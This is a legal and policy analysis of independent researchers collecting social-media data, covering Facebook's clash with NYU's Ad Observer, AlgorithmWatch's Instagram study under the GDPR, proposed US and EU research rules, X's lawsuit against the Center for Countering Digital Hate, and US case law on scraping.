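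A code review covers only one version of an add-on and can't show what researchers do with data on their own servers. The NYU add-on's page in the Mozilla catalogue lists permission to access a user's data on all of facebook.com, so a later version could have collected much more. Facebook would face this problem with every add-on that claimed to be for research, and Mozilla itself acknowledged that deciding which outsiders to trust is difficult. This difficulty justifies setting conditions, such as approving each version of the code or auditing the servers, but not refusing a tool that people have already examined.

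Clark also accused the team of programming the add-on to evade Facebook's detection systems. Facebook had inserted invisible letters into the word "Sponsored" to confuse software that looked for it, so a program might read "SpSonSsoSredS". It had also blocked automated clicks on the targeting menu. Any tool that collected the explanations had to get around such measures.

Facebook's penalty is harder to reconcile with its stated purpose. The company closed the researchers' accounts but, as The Markup noticed, did not disable the add-on, so volunteers could keep sending ads. Any risk the add-on posed to bystanders remained, while the researchers lost access to archives that Facebook had prepared for outsiders. The company had shown in 2019 that it could disable this kind of collection directly.

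Clark's remaining argument was that the team had turned down better data. Facebook had offered researchers a data set on ad targeting during the 2020 election, available in a closed environment, and called it more comprehensive than the volunteers' data. It covered only ads that ran from 3 August to 3 November 2020, so researchers could not use it to study the weeks before 6 January 2021 or anything current. It also came from Facebook, so it could not replace an independent check of Facebook's records.

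### The Knight Institute's safe harbour

The Knight Institute had proposed a solution to this dispute three years earlier. On 6 August 2018, acting for five journalists and researchers, it asked Facebook to amend its terms of service to allow automated collection and test accounts for public-interest projects that protected users' privacy. More than 200 researchers endorsed the proposal in an open letter in June 2019, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *More than 200 Researchers Support Knight Institute Call to Facilitate Research* (2019). Columbia Journalism Review's *Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook's rules?* (2018) raised the objection that Cambridge Analytica's data had come from automated harvesting and that Russia's Internet Research Agency had run fake accounts.

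Facebook considered the proposal for months and rejected it, saying that it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute answered in 2022 that American health privacy law already draws such a line, since it lets researchers use medical records under set conditions, in some cases without the patient's consent. Its white paper included a draft statute under which nobody could sue or prosecute a person for collecting data in a project that met these conditions:

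| Condition | What the draft requires | How Ad Observer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Automated collection, data donation (including through add-ons) or test accounts | Volunteers donated data through an add-on |
| Information | Public material, or ads with the advertiser's name and the targeting explanation shown to users | Close match |
| Purpose | To inform the public about matters of public concern, with no other use of the data | The team published its findings on political ads |
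| Privacy | Reasonable measures against theft, misuse and publication of data that readily identifies a user without consent, except public officials and public figures | Strong for volunteers and their friends, uncertain for private individuals who advertise |
| Government | No sharing with government bodies or help with their surveillance | No conflict with the project's stated aims |
| Technical burden | No material strain on the platform | The add-on copied ads that volunteers were already viewing |

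The FTC would have 180 days to write detailed rules, and platforms with more than 100 million monthly users would report each year on whether the privacy measures were working. Test accounts would also have to avoid misleading other users.

The draft's protection depends on the project, not the researcher's profession, so anyone could qualify, with or without a university post or a press card. This avoids having platforms or agencies decide who counts as a journalist, and it also means that nobody certifies a project in advance. If a platform sued, the researcher would have to prove in court that the project met the conditions. A researcher who turned out to be harvesting data for a political consultancy would lose the protection.

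The draft statute matches Ad Observer because Edelson and McCoy commented on it. Yet it would not have prevented what happened to them, because it bars lawsuits and prosecutions, and Facebook brought neither. According to the white paper, platforms could keep their technical barriers and build new ones, and nothing in the draft stops a company from closing an account. The 2018 amendment to Facebook's terms would have helped more, because Facebook could not have punished a project for violating the terms if it complied with them.

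### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar copied the Knight draft almost word for word into a broader bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. They released a draft of the bill in 2021, and Coons introduced it in 2022 and again in 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*. The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023) combines a right to data held by platforms with a safe harbour for people who collect data themselves.

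The right to data, in sections 2 to 5, would apply to platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States. Only researchers affiliated with an American university or non-profit organisation would qualify, which excludes freelancers and staff of commercial newspapers. The National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, would judge a project's scientific merit, and the FTC would set its privacy safeguards, which could include encryption, removal of identifying details, a secure computing environment and logs of every keystroke. Researchers could not access private messages, biometric data or precise locations, try to re-identify anyone, or pass the data on. The FTC would review their findings before publication to check for personal information and trade secrets.

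In return, a platform could not end an approved project's access unless it reasonably believed the researchers had broken the safeguards, and the FTC would promptly review its decision. Section 4 would also protect a platform that follows the rules from lawsuits over the release of the data, which addresses the fear of liability that had delayed Social Science One.

Section 8 contains the safe harbour, which is open to anyone, as in the Knight draft. It drops that draft's ban on passing data to government bodies but tightens the conditions for donated data. Volunteers must give explicit consent, and researchers must avoid collecting or keeping non-public information that would readily identify other users unless those users consent. Section 8 also lets researchers name an ad's advertiser. That resolves most of Facebook's complaint about Ad Observer, because the bill, like Facebook, counts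 advertisers as users. Section 9 would require platforms to maintain a public ad library, but without outside data, researchers would still struggle to discover what a platform had left out.

Congress has not passed any version of the bill. Coons and Bill Cassidy introduced the current one on 1 December 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025). Senator David McCormick joined them in January 2026. The bill was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *S. 3292 (119th) Bill Overview*, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors say it keeps the ad library and the protection for people who collect public-facing data (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency*, 2026).

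According to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, the new safe harbour protects against platforms' lawsuits but does not cover biometric data, genetic data or certain sexual images. Coons's 2025 draft amendment to a child-protection bill in the U.S. Senate contains a safe harbour with the same exclusions. This version expressly covers browser add-ons and information about ads, does not apply its limit on naming people to advertisers, and provides that collection meeting its conditions is not, on its own, unauthorised access to a computer.

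Any of these texts would have given Edelson and McCoy a good defence if Facebook had sued them, but Facebook could still have closed their accounts. Only the right to data would have restrained Facebook, by protecting access to whatever data the FTC and the National Science Foundation had approved. With that data, the team could have studied targeting in far more detail than the volunteers' copies allowed, but it would still have needed the add-on to find political ads that Facebook had failed to label.

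## AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study and what the GDPR requires of researchers

In May 2021, three months before it closed the NYU researchers' accounts, Facebook objected to a similar project in Germany. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, was using volunteers' browsers to study how Instagram, which Facebook owns, ranks pictures. This time Facebook cited the GDPR, which supports only part of its complaint. AlgorithmWatch ended the project in July 2021 because it could not risk a lawsuit, so no court ruled on the complaint.

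### The study and the meeting that ended it

AlgorithmWatch launched the project on 3 March 2020, with newsrooms in France, the Netherlands and Germany as partners. Over 14 months, about 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that copied their Instagram feeds and sent the copies to the organisation's database.

AlgorithmWatch published the first investigation in June 2020. Twenty-six volunteers had followed 37 people who used Instagram professionally, for example to advertise brands. The team compared everything these creators posted with the posts that reached the volunteers. Software picked out pictures of women in bikinis or underwear and of bare-chested men. Posts with such pictures made up 21% of what the creators published, but 30% of the creators' posts in the volunteers' feeds. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram was probably encouraging creators to show their bodies in particular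 ways. It also found that politicians were likely to reach more people if they avoided text in their posts.

Facebook denied both findings. The findings have limits, since 26 volunteers cannot represent Instagram's users, and AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that it could not precisely audit the algorithm. But Facebook's criticism was hard to answer because it lacked specifics. The company told AlgorithmWatch in May 2020 that the research was "flawed in a number of ways", and in March 2021 that it had found problems with the methodology, but it did not list the problems either time.

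In early May 2021, Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. It complained that the project broke Facebook's terms of service, which forbid automated data collection, and violated the GDPR because the add-on collected data from people who had never agreed to take part. Facebook said it would have to move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter on Facebook's terms. AlgorithmWatch took this as a thinly veiled threat. Facebook later denied that it had threatened to sue. The phrase does not mention legal action, but a small organisation could understandably read it that way.

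On 13 July AlgorithmWatch decided to end the project and delete the data, leaving its media partners with anonymised copies. It said it could not risk going to court against a company worth a trillion dollars. It made the story public only in August, after Facebook had closed the NYU accounts. Facebook stopped the AlgorithmWatch study without suing, closing an account or asking a regulator to look at the privacy complaint.

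Facebook's complaint about its terms was stronger than its complaint about the GDPR. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were only accessing and sharing their own feeds, but the clause it quoted makes no exception for a user's own feed. AlgorithmWatch also pointed out that Facebook could rewrite the terms with 30 days' notice. As with Ad Observer, Facebook was enforcing a rule it had written and could relax. But it could not relax the GDPR, so it matters whether the study violated the regulation.

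### Whether deleted data counts

AlgorithmWatch answered the privacy complaint by pointing to its published source code. The organisation said the code showed that its server deleted non-participants' data as soon as it arrived.

Deleting bystanders' data greatly reduces the risk to them, but the GDPR still applies to the study. Collecting, transmitting and erasing personal data all count as processing, so AlgorithmWatch processed bystanders' data even if it held the data for less than a second. The team also had to keep information about creators' and politicians' posts to compare them with what volunteers saw, so the deletion cannot have covered everyone in the feeds.

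A better design would filter the feed on the volunteer's own computer and send only the posts the study needs. An Amsterdam team had used this approach years earlier in its Robin browser tool. AlgorithmWatch might still have been responsible for what its software did on those computers, but bystanders' pictures would not have reached its server.

### Who was responsible and on what legal basis

AlgorithmWatch was the controller, because it decided what to collect and why. The volunteers chose to install the add-on but did not design the study. The partner newsrooms could have been joint controllers if they helped decide what data the add-on collected. In that case, they and AlgorithmWatch would have needed an arrangement setting out who answered requests from the people whose data was collected.

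Facebook was not responsible for AlgorithmWatch's copy, but it had a duty to protect its own systems, and it had reason to worry about scraping that spring. In April 2021, details of about 533 million Facebook users appeared online, and the Irish data protection regulator opened an inquiry that ended in a €265 million fine in 2022. But that case concerned search and contact tools that let strangers match phone numbers to accounts in bulk. Copying a feed that Instagram has already shown to a volunteer does not exploit that kind of weakness.

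AlgorithmWatch could rely on consent for the volunteers' own data. Facebook's objection that other people "never agreed" would have been decisive only if consent were the only legal basis. A private organisation can rely on a task in the public interest only if a law gives it such a task, so the realistic basis for processing these other people's data was legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f).

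The GDPR's legitimate interests basis has three requirements. The controller must be pursuing a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Finding out how a platform with a very large audience ranks pictures is clearly a lawful interest. Copying real feeds was necessary to learn what real users saw, but keeping every post was not, which is a good argument for deleting the posts the study did not need.

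The balance then depends on whose post the add-on copied. A professional creator who posts publicly to attract customers can expect strangers to examine those posts. Someone who shares a picture with 40 approved followers does not expect this, even if one of them decides to join a study. If the add-on captured posts from private accounts, Facebook's complaint would have been strongest on this point, even if the posts were deleted immediately. The GDPR also requires particular care when the person is a child. A filter that skips private accounts would remove most of this problem and have little effect on a study of creators and politicians.

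### Sensitive data and the duty to inform people

Legitimate interests are not enough for special-category data, which also needs an exception under Article 9. Instagram feeds contain a lot of this data, such as pictures of people at prayer or in hospital beds. The accounts in a volunteer's feed may also reveal the volunteer's own politics. Volunteers can give explicit consent for the use of their own data. For politicians and public creators, AlgorithmWatch could have used the exception for data people have "manifestly made public", although this does not cover everything one person posts about another.

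Posts shared with a limited group of followers do not fit that exception, but the GDPR lets national law authorise research on them. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act permits scientific research on special-category data without consent if the processing is necessary and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. Researchers who want to measure whether a system treats ethnic or religious groups differently face further rules on sensitive data.

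Article 14 also requires a controller that obtains people's data from someone else to inform those people, normally within a month. AlgorithmWatch could not reasonably have written to everyone whose picture appeared in 1,500 feeds. It would have had to keep the usernames it was deleting, and under Article 11 a controller need not keep identifying data merely to comply with the regulation. Article 14(5)(b) lifts the duty when informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly in scientific research. The controller must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. A clear notice on the project's website would probably have been enough for bystanders.

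Writing to the 37 creators, however, would not have been a disproportionate effort. Article 14(5)(b) also applies when informing people would seriously impair the aims of the processing, and AlgorithmWatch could have argued that creators who knew about the study might post different pictures. That argument is weaker once the collection has ended. A careful team would have contacted the creators then, or recorded its reasons for not doing so.

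### Article 89 and Facebook's remaining objections

Researchers who rely on the GDPR's concessions to research must follow the safeguards in Article 89. They must collect no more data than they need. They must use data that no longer identifies anyone if that is enough to answer their research question, and otherwise should replace names with codes where they can. AlgorithmWatch did some of this. It deleted bystanders' data, gave its media partners anonymised data, published its code and designed the add-on so that Facebook could not identify the volunteers.

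Facebook was right on two points. First, the add-on processed the data of people who had not agreed, and the deletion on the server came too late to prevent this. Second, posts from private accounts, especially sensitive posts, needed a justification that the volunteers could not supply. Filtering on the volunteer's computer, leaving out private accounts and publishing a notice to bystanders would largely solve both problems. Facebook was wrong to suggest that everyone in a feed must consent. The GDPR did not require AlgorithmWatch to abandon the project instead of changing the add-on.

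### What counts as scientific research

Several of these arguments are easier to make if the project counts as scientific research. The German provision on sensitive data applies only to scientific, historical or statistical work. Researchers may also reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it for longer, and refuse to erase it if doing so would seriously impair their work. People can object to the use of their data in research, but researchers may reject the objection if the work is necessary for a task in the public interest.

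The GDPR does not define scientific research. Its preamble calls for a broad interpretation that includes privately funded work, which leaves a campaign group to guess whether a regulator would accept its project. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has now proposed a test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) set out six factors:

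1. The researchers work methodically, with a hypothesis or, in exploratory work, a stated objective.
2. They follow the ethical standards of their field.
3. They aim for verifiable results, open their methods and data to criticism, normally through peer review, and share what they find.
4. They work independently, with the freedom to choose their questions and methods and to publish, and have suitable qualifications.
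5. They aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, though they may have commercial aims as well.
6. Their work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

A project that meets all six factors can be presumed to be scientific research. If it meets fewer, the controller must show why the work still qualifies, and each factor the project meets strengthens the case. A retailer that studies its customers' purchases to plan its marketing meets none of them. It does not publish the results, and its marketing staff do the work solely for the company's benefit.

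The guidelines also affect the balancing test for legitimate interests. Both commercial and non-profit researchers can often give their work significant weight in that test, because the EDPB considers that genuine science benefits the whole of society. This would have helped AlgorithmWatch in a close case, but researchers still have to show that the data is necessary and protect the people in it.

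In one example in the guidelines, an invented start-up, GSPM AI GmbH, wants to study bias in generative AI models. It applies to a foundation that requires established scientific methods, ethical review and public results, but lets the researchers choose their methods. The company forms a joint group with a university faculty, which brings in qualified researchers, and the university's ethics board reviews the plan. The partners publish a peer-reviewed paper, and the company may still use the results commercially. The EDPB concludes that this is scientific research.

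The example confirms that testing an AI system for bias can count as science, even when an AI company does it. It is less helpful for finding the minimum a project needs to qualify, because this one has a university, a grant, an ethics board and a peer-reviewed paper, and many outside investigations have none of these.

### Campaign groups and the qualifications factor

Under the fourth factor, the people who process the data should have academic qualifications, such as a doctorate, or scientific ones, such as "proven experience or recognition" in the field. This applies to the researchers and not to their employer, which the EDPB expressly says may be a non-profit organisation or a company. People without such qualifications can also work under the supervision of someone who has them.

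An organisation that has published several technical audits should be able to show proven experience. A new group, or one whose best programmer is self-taught, would find this harder and might need an academic supervisor. Supervision could improve the work, but it would also give universities some control over which outside investigations benefit from the research rules. A controversial group may struggle to find a supervisor.

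Campaign groups may have more trouble with the rest of the fourth factor, which requires independence from outside pressure and from the researchers' own prejudices. AlgorithmWatch campaigns for platforms to be more open, and Facebook could have argued that the group had decided its conclusions in advance. Under the guidelines, researchers may hold opinions but should be open about their uncertainties and about any assumptions and values that could influence the work. A campaign group can meet that standard by publishing its method before it collects data and by reporting results that do not suit its cause.

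On these tests, the Instagram study has a reasonable claim to be scientific research. It had a clear question, a systematic comparison and public code. Its weakest point was verification. Newspapers reported the findings, but that does not replace peer review. AlgorithmWatch also deleted its own data when it closed the project, so other researchers would have to rely on the anonymised copies.

The April 2026 guidelines are a draft, on which the EDPB (2026) invited comments until 25 June, so the final wording may differ. They also do not cover the national laws that authorise research on sensitive data, so an investigator in Berlin still has to read the German statute alongside them.

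### The separate exemption for journalism

AlgorithmWatch's partners included *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in Germany and Mediapart in France, and newspapers can qualify for exemptions from the GDPR without proving that they are doing science. Article 85 requires each member state to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Where necessary for this purpose, states must create exemptions from most of the regulation for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression. The exemptions can cover the need for a legal basis, the ban on using special-category data, the duty to inform people and the right of access.

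The protection for journalism can be much stronger than the rules for research. A newspaper could hardly investigate anyone if it had to notify everyone in its files or show them its notes on request. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted journalism broadly. In its 2008 *Satamedia* judgment, under the law that preceded the GDPR, it held that anyone's activity can be journalistic if its object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. In 2019, in *Buivids*, it held that a man who filmed police officers and posted the video on YouTube might qualify although he was not a professional journalist, but added that not everything people publish online is journalism.

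Each country writes its own exemption, so researchers can have different duties for the same project in different countries. Sweden's Data Protection Act exempts anyone who processes data for journalistic purposes from Articles 5 to 30 and 35 to 50 of the GDPR, which removes nearly all the duties discussed so far but leaves those on security and data breaches. In Germany, state press laws and a treaty between the states grant a similarly wide exemption, but mainly to broadcasters and press companies. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* clearly benefits, but AlgorithmWatch, which also publishes investigations, would have had to persuade a regulator or court that it belonged in the same category.

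A project that combines science and reporting therefore has to decide which rules govern each part of its work. A non-profit might rely on the research rules to build a data set, while its newsroom partner relies on the journalism exemption to analyse it and publish the story. Neither the research rules nor the journalism exemption affects the platform's terms of service, so Facebook could have made its contractual complaint against a newspaper too.

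### How the Digital Omnibus would change the research rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must agree on a text before the law changes. The proposal would give the GDPR its first definition of scientific research. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that copyright law also relies on the concept without defining it, so the new definition could later affect who may copy data for text and data mining.

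The Commission's definition covers research that adds to scientific knowledge or applies existing knowledge in new ways, aims to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follows the ethical standards of its field. It expressly includes technological development and allows commercial aims. It does not mention independence or verifiable results, so a company's work on its own products could qualify fairly easily.

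The Council first removed the definition. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* because the definition determines who benefits from the GDPR's research concessions. EDRi feared that companies would present the reuse of customers' data for AI development as science. The EU's data protection authorities, however, welcomed a common definition for legal certainty, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

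In April 2026 several governments asked to restore the definition. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) presents a new version, based partly on guidelines the EDPB had adopted two days earlier. By June, the draft in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) required independent work, a systematic method and verifiable, transparent results. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that governments were due to approve a position that month, but a group led by Germany asked for more time. They agreed on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article by Tomas Rudl on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against.

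The main changes for researchers, with the Council's drafting as it stood in June unless marked otherwise, are these:

| Rule | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of scientific research | None, only a broad description in the preamble | Contribution to knowledge, social benefit and ethical standards | Adds independence, a systematic method and verifiable results |
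| Reuse of existing data for research | Allowed with safeguards, on the presumption that the new purpose is compatible with the old one | States expressly that no separate compatibility test is needed | Keeps this and ties it to the safeguards in Article 89 |
| Informing people who supplied their own data | Required for a new purpose, unless they already know | No duty if it is impossible, disproportionate or seriously harmful to the research | Keeps the exception, but only when the same controller reuses the data |
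| Research as a legitimate interest | Judged case by case | The preamble says research pursues a legitimate interest | The preamble says research may rely on this basis |
| Definition of personal data | Any information about an identifiable person | Depends on whether the holder of the data could identify the person | October position keeps the current definition |

The change in the last row could have made a large practical difference. Platforms often replace names with codes, which is called pseudonymisation, before they give data to researchers. Under the Commission's proposal, a university that had no realistic way to reverse the codes could have treated the file as outside the GDPR, and so could a company that bought such a file for advertising. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council rejected the change and chose to add rules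 on pseudonymisation instead.

The October position appears to have kept a definition of research. Science Europe, an association of research organisations and funders, welcomed the progress in the Council's mandate in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November. It asked for wording that also recognises basic research, exploratory research and attempts to reproduce earlier results. Reproduction matters for audits because a second team that repeats a feed study may establish whether the first result was correct, even if it discovers nothing new.

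Most of these changes would have a modest effect on a project like AlgorithmWatch's. The exception to the duty to inform covers people who gave their own data, such as the volunteers, and Article 14 already contains an exception for bystanders. The definition would matter more, because the Council's emphasis on independence and verifiable results suits outside investigators, who usually publish their methods, better than it suits a company studying its own customers in private. A separate clause would let organisations refuse access requests they can show to be abusive, which would affect investigators who use such requests.

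Parliament has not settled its position, and its two lead negotiators disagree. Aura Salla has proposed a definition modelled on the OECD's description of research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would limit it to autonomous work in the public interest and drop the reference to commercial aims. Wyber describes amendments from other members, some stating that training and testing AI systems can be research and others excluding AI development and training altogether. The exclusions seem aimed at AI companies, but unless Parliament drafts them carefully, they could create doubt about whether a university is doing research when it trains a small model to find out why a larger one is biased.

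The Council's text also has a clause on AI companies' own use of personal data. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy organisation noyb argues that the clause would make nearly any processing "in the context of AI" lawful as a legitimate interest. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* describes it more cautiously, as permission to train AI on personal data under the existing legitimate-interests rule, with a right to object. If the clause is as broad as noyb argues, an outsider who tests an AI system might also be able to invoke it. Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that.

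## X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate and American scraping law

AlgorithmWatch closed its Instagram project because it could not risk a lawsuit. In July 2023, X sued another non-profit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which has branches in London and Washington. X sought at least tens of millions of dollars over the Center's reports about hate speech and false health claims on the platform. X's lawyers said the case was about the security of users' data. A federal judge in California concluded that X wanted to punish its critics and dismissed the case in March 2024, but did not decide whether the Center had been allowed to scrape the site.

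### What the Center collected and what X claimed

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) describes two ways the Center obtained posts, assuming for the sake of argument that X's factual allegations are true. The first was scraping. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he let tens of thousands of banned accounts return. The Center chose ten of them and collected 9,615 of their public posts with SNScrape, which works through Twitter's search function. The Center had opened a Twitter account in 2019 and accepted terms of service that banned scraping without permission. Its February 2023 report, *Toxic Twitter*, estimated that the ten accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising.

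The second way was through Brandwatch, a company that licenses posts from X and sells businesses tools for analysing them. The Center was not a Brandwatch customer, but the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, was, and X alleged that the foundation had shared its login with the Center. The Center used Brandwatch data for a 2021 report that traced almost two-thirds of anti-vaccine content on social media to twelve people. It used the tool again in November 2022 to dispute Musk's claim that hate speech on the platform had declined.

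X made four claims. It said that the scraping breached a contract, and that using the borrowed login violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-intrusion law. The other two claims accused the Center of interfering with Brandwatch's contract with X and of causing Brandwatch to break it. X said that at least eight advertisers had paused spending after seeing the Center's publications and at least five had put planned campaigns on hold. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the Center had published falsehoods knowingly or recklessly.

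### Why the judge dismissed the case

Michigan Public (2024) reported that Judge Charles Breyer spent most of a February 2024 hearing asking X's lawyer why the company had sued at all. A month later, Breyer wrote in his order that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

California has a law against lawsuits meant to silence people. It lets a defendant ask for early dismissal of claims that arise from speech on a public issue, and the plaintiff must then show a reasonable probability of winning. X argued that the law did not apply because its complaint was about how the Center got the data, not what the Center published. Breyer disagreed and treated the data collection as newsgathering, which the law also protects. Investigators can therefore use this law in California even when a platform complains only about their methods.

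The contract claim failed because X could not recover the damages it sought. In California, a party that breaks a contract owes only the losses it could reasonably have foreseen when it made the agreement. The Center made its agreement in 2019, when it could not have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter and reinstate banned accounts, or that a report on ten of them would cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

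Breyer also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Under it, a company cannot avoid the strict rules for defamation by suing for breach of contract and claiming the same harm to its reputation. The test is whether the loss would have occurred without the publication. In an earlier case, Planned Parenthood, a reproductive health organisation, recovered the cost of extra security after activists secretly filmed its staff, because it would have needed the security even if the videos had never appeared. X's lawyer conceded that X had alleged no loss it would have suffered if the Center had scraped the posts and thrown them away.

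X then offered to add losses of that kind, citing engineers' time, the load on its servers and new anti-scraping measures costing up to $100,000 or more. Breyer refused because the Center had collected a small number of public posts with the site's own search tool and had described its method in the report, which left X little to investigate.

X argued on privacy grounds that users expect to be able to edit or delete their posts, and lose that control once someone has copied them. This is a real concern for a person who regrets a post and takes it down, but a much weaker one for ten accounts whose posts had been seen 2.5 billion times. Breyer noted that the Center had taken no private information.

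The intrusion claim failed because the act requires at least $5,000 in losses from technological harm, such as corrupted files. The Center had damaged no data, and the servers it reached belonged to Brandwatch. The two claims about Brandwatch's contract failed partly because any lapse in Brandwatch's security must have happened before the Center gained access, so the Center had not caused it. Breyer also dismissed the claims against the European Climate Foundation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024).

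Breyer did not decide whether the Center's use of the search tool counted as scraping under X's terms, whether California should refuse to enforce a scraping ban against public-interest research, or whether logging in with the foundation's password was unauthorised access. A platform that could prove a foreseeable cost from the scraping itself would have a better case than X had.

### The appeal and X's new terms

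X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed sceptical of X at the oral argument in late September 2026. One questioned the claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. The appeal still appears to be undecided. The result matters because a published Ninth Circuit decision would bind every federal trial court in the region, unlike Breyer's order, which does not bind other judges.

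X's revised terms of November 2024 charge anyone who accesses more than a million posts in 24 hours $15,000 per million, so five million posts in a day would cost $75,000. The Center's 9,615 posts would not have triggered the charge. Setting the amount in advance may get around the foreseeability problem, although courts can refuse to enforce a fixed sum that works as a penalty. The terms also send most disputes to courts in Texas, outside the Ninth Circuit.

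X did not sue the Center for defamation, but it has brought defamation claims against Media Matters, an American group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside neo-Nazi posts. *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that X pursued these claims in several places for 15 months before the group tried to bring the cases together in San Francisco. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order blocking the Irish suit because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). The ruling did not concern scraping, but it exposes a limit of Breyer's reasoning. Irish courts do not apply the First Amendment, so an investigator whose work is read abroad may lose that protection.

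### Three rulings on computer-intrusion law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or who exceed the access they have. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service violated the Act. If it did, a researcher who signed up under a false name might be committing a federal crime.

*Sandvig v. Barr* began in 2016, when a group of academics and a news publisher challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. Two of the academics, the computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers on recruitment websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or gender. The sites' terms banned false information. In 2018 Judge John Bates let part of the case continue, comparing scraping to using a tape recorder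 instead of taking notes. In March 2020 he held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not, by itself, a crime under the act. Because the planned study was not a crime, he dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. A recruitment site could still have closed the fictitious accounts or sued for breach of contract.

The Supreme Court considered the same law in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded authorised access, because the act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to see. The majority worried that the government's reading would criminalise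 people who break everyday rules, such as an employer's ban on personal use of a work computer.

After *Van Buren*, a researcher with a valid account does not commit this crime merely by using it for a study that the platform forbids. But the court expressly left open whether a written rule can close off part of a computer or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can. A platform could still argue that its terms bar researchers from certain pages altogether, rather than only restricting what they do there.

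In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a data company had scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn ordered hiQ to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued to be allowed to continue. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*. The Ninth Circuit held that copying pages anyone can open probably does not count as access without authorisation, even after the owner objects. It also warned that letting platforms decide who may collect public data could create "information monopolies".

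hiQ nevertheless lost. In November 2022 the trial judge, Edward Chen, found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping, and that its contractors had broken it by using fake accounts. The following month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. It also agreed that LinkedIn could establish liability under the intrusion law for the contractors' use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. An agreement between two companies sets no precedent, but that part of it should worry anyone who runs test accounts. The case made clear that scraping can be lawful under the intrusion statute and still break a contract.

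### The Bright Data rulings on terms of service

Two suits against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, then tested how far a contract can restrict scraping. Meta sued it in 2023 for collecting public information from Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had held accounts on both services and so had agreed to Meta's terms. In January 2024 Chen ruled for Bright Data. He read the terms as covering what people did as account holders, not the copying of information any visitor could see, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in.

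That ruling depends on the wording of Meta's terms at the time. Meta has since extended its ban on automated collection to people who are not logged in, but it would still have to show that a logged-out visitor had agreed to the ban. American courts are reluctant to find agreement when a site merely links to its terms at the bottom of a page. A researcher who has read the terms, or received a letter quoting them, is in a weaker position.

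In X's suit against Bright Data, Judge William Alsup held in May 2024 that X could not use its terms to gain the power to sue others for copying its users' posts. X holds only a non-exclusive licence to the posts, which does not give it that power under copyright law. Copyright law lets an author object to copying but permits some copying without consent, as fair use. If X could ban all copying by contract, it would take control of the posts away from the users who wrote them and remove the public's right to make fair use of them. Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) attributes the defeat partly to X's misunderstanding of copyright.

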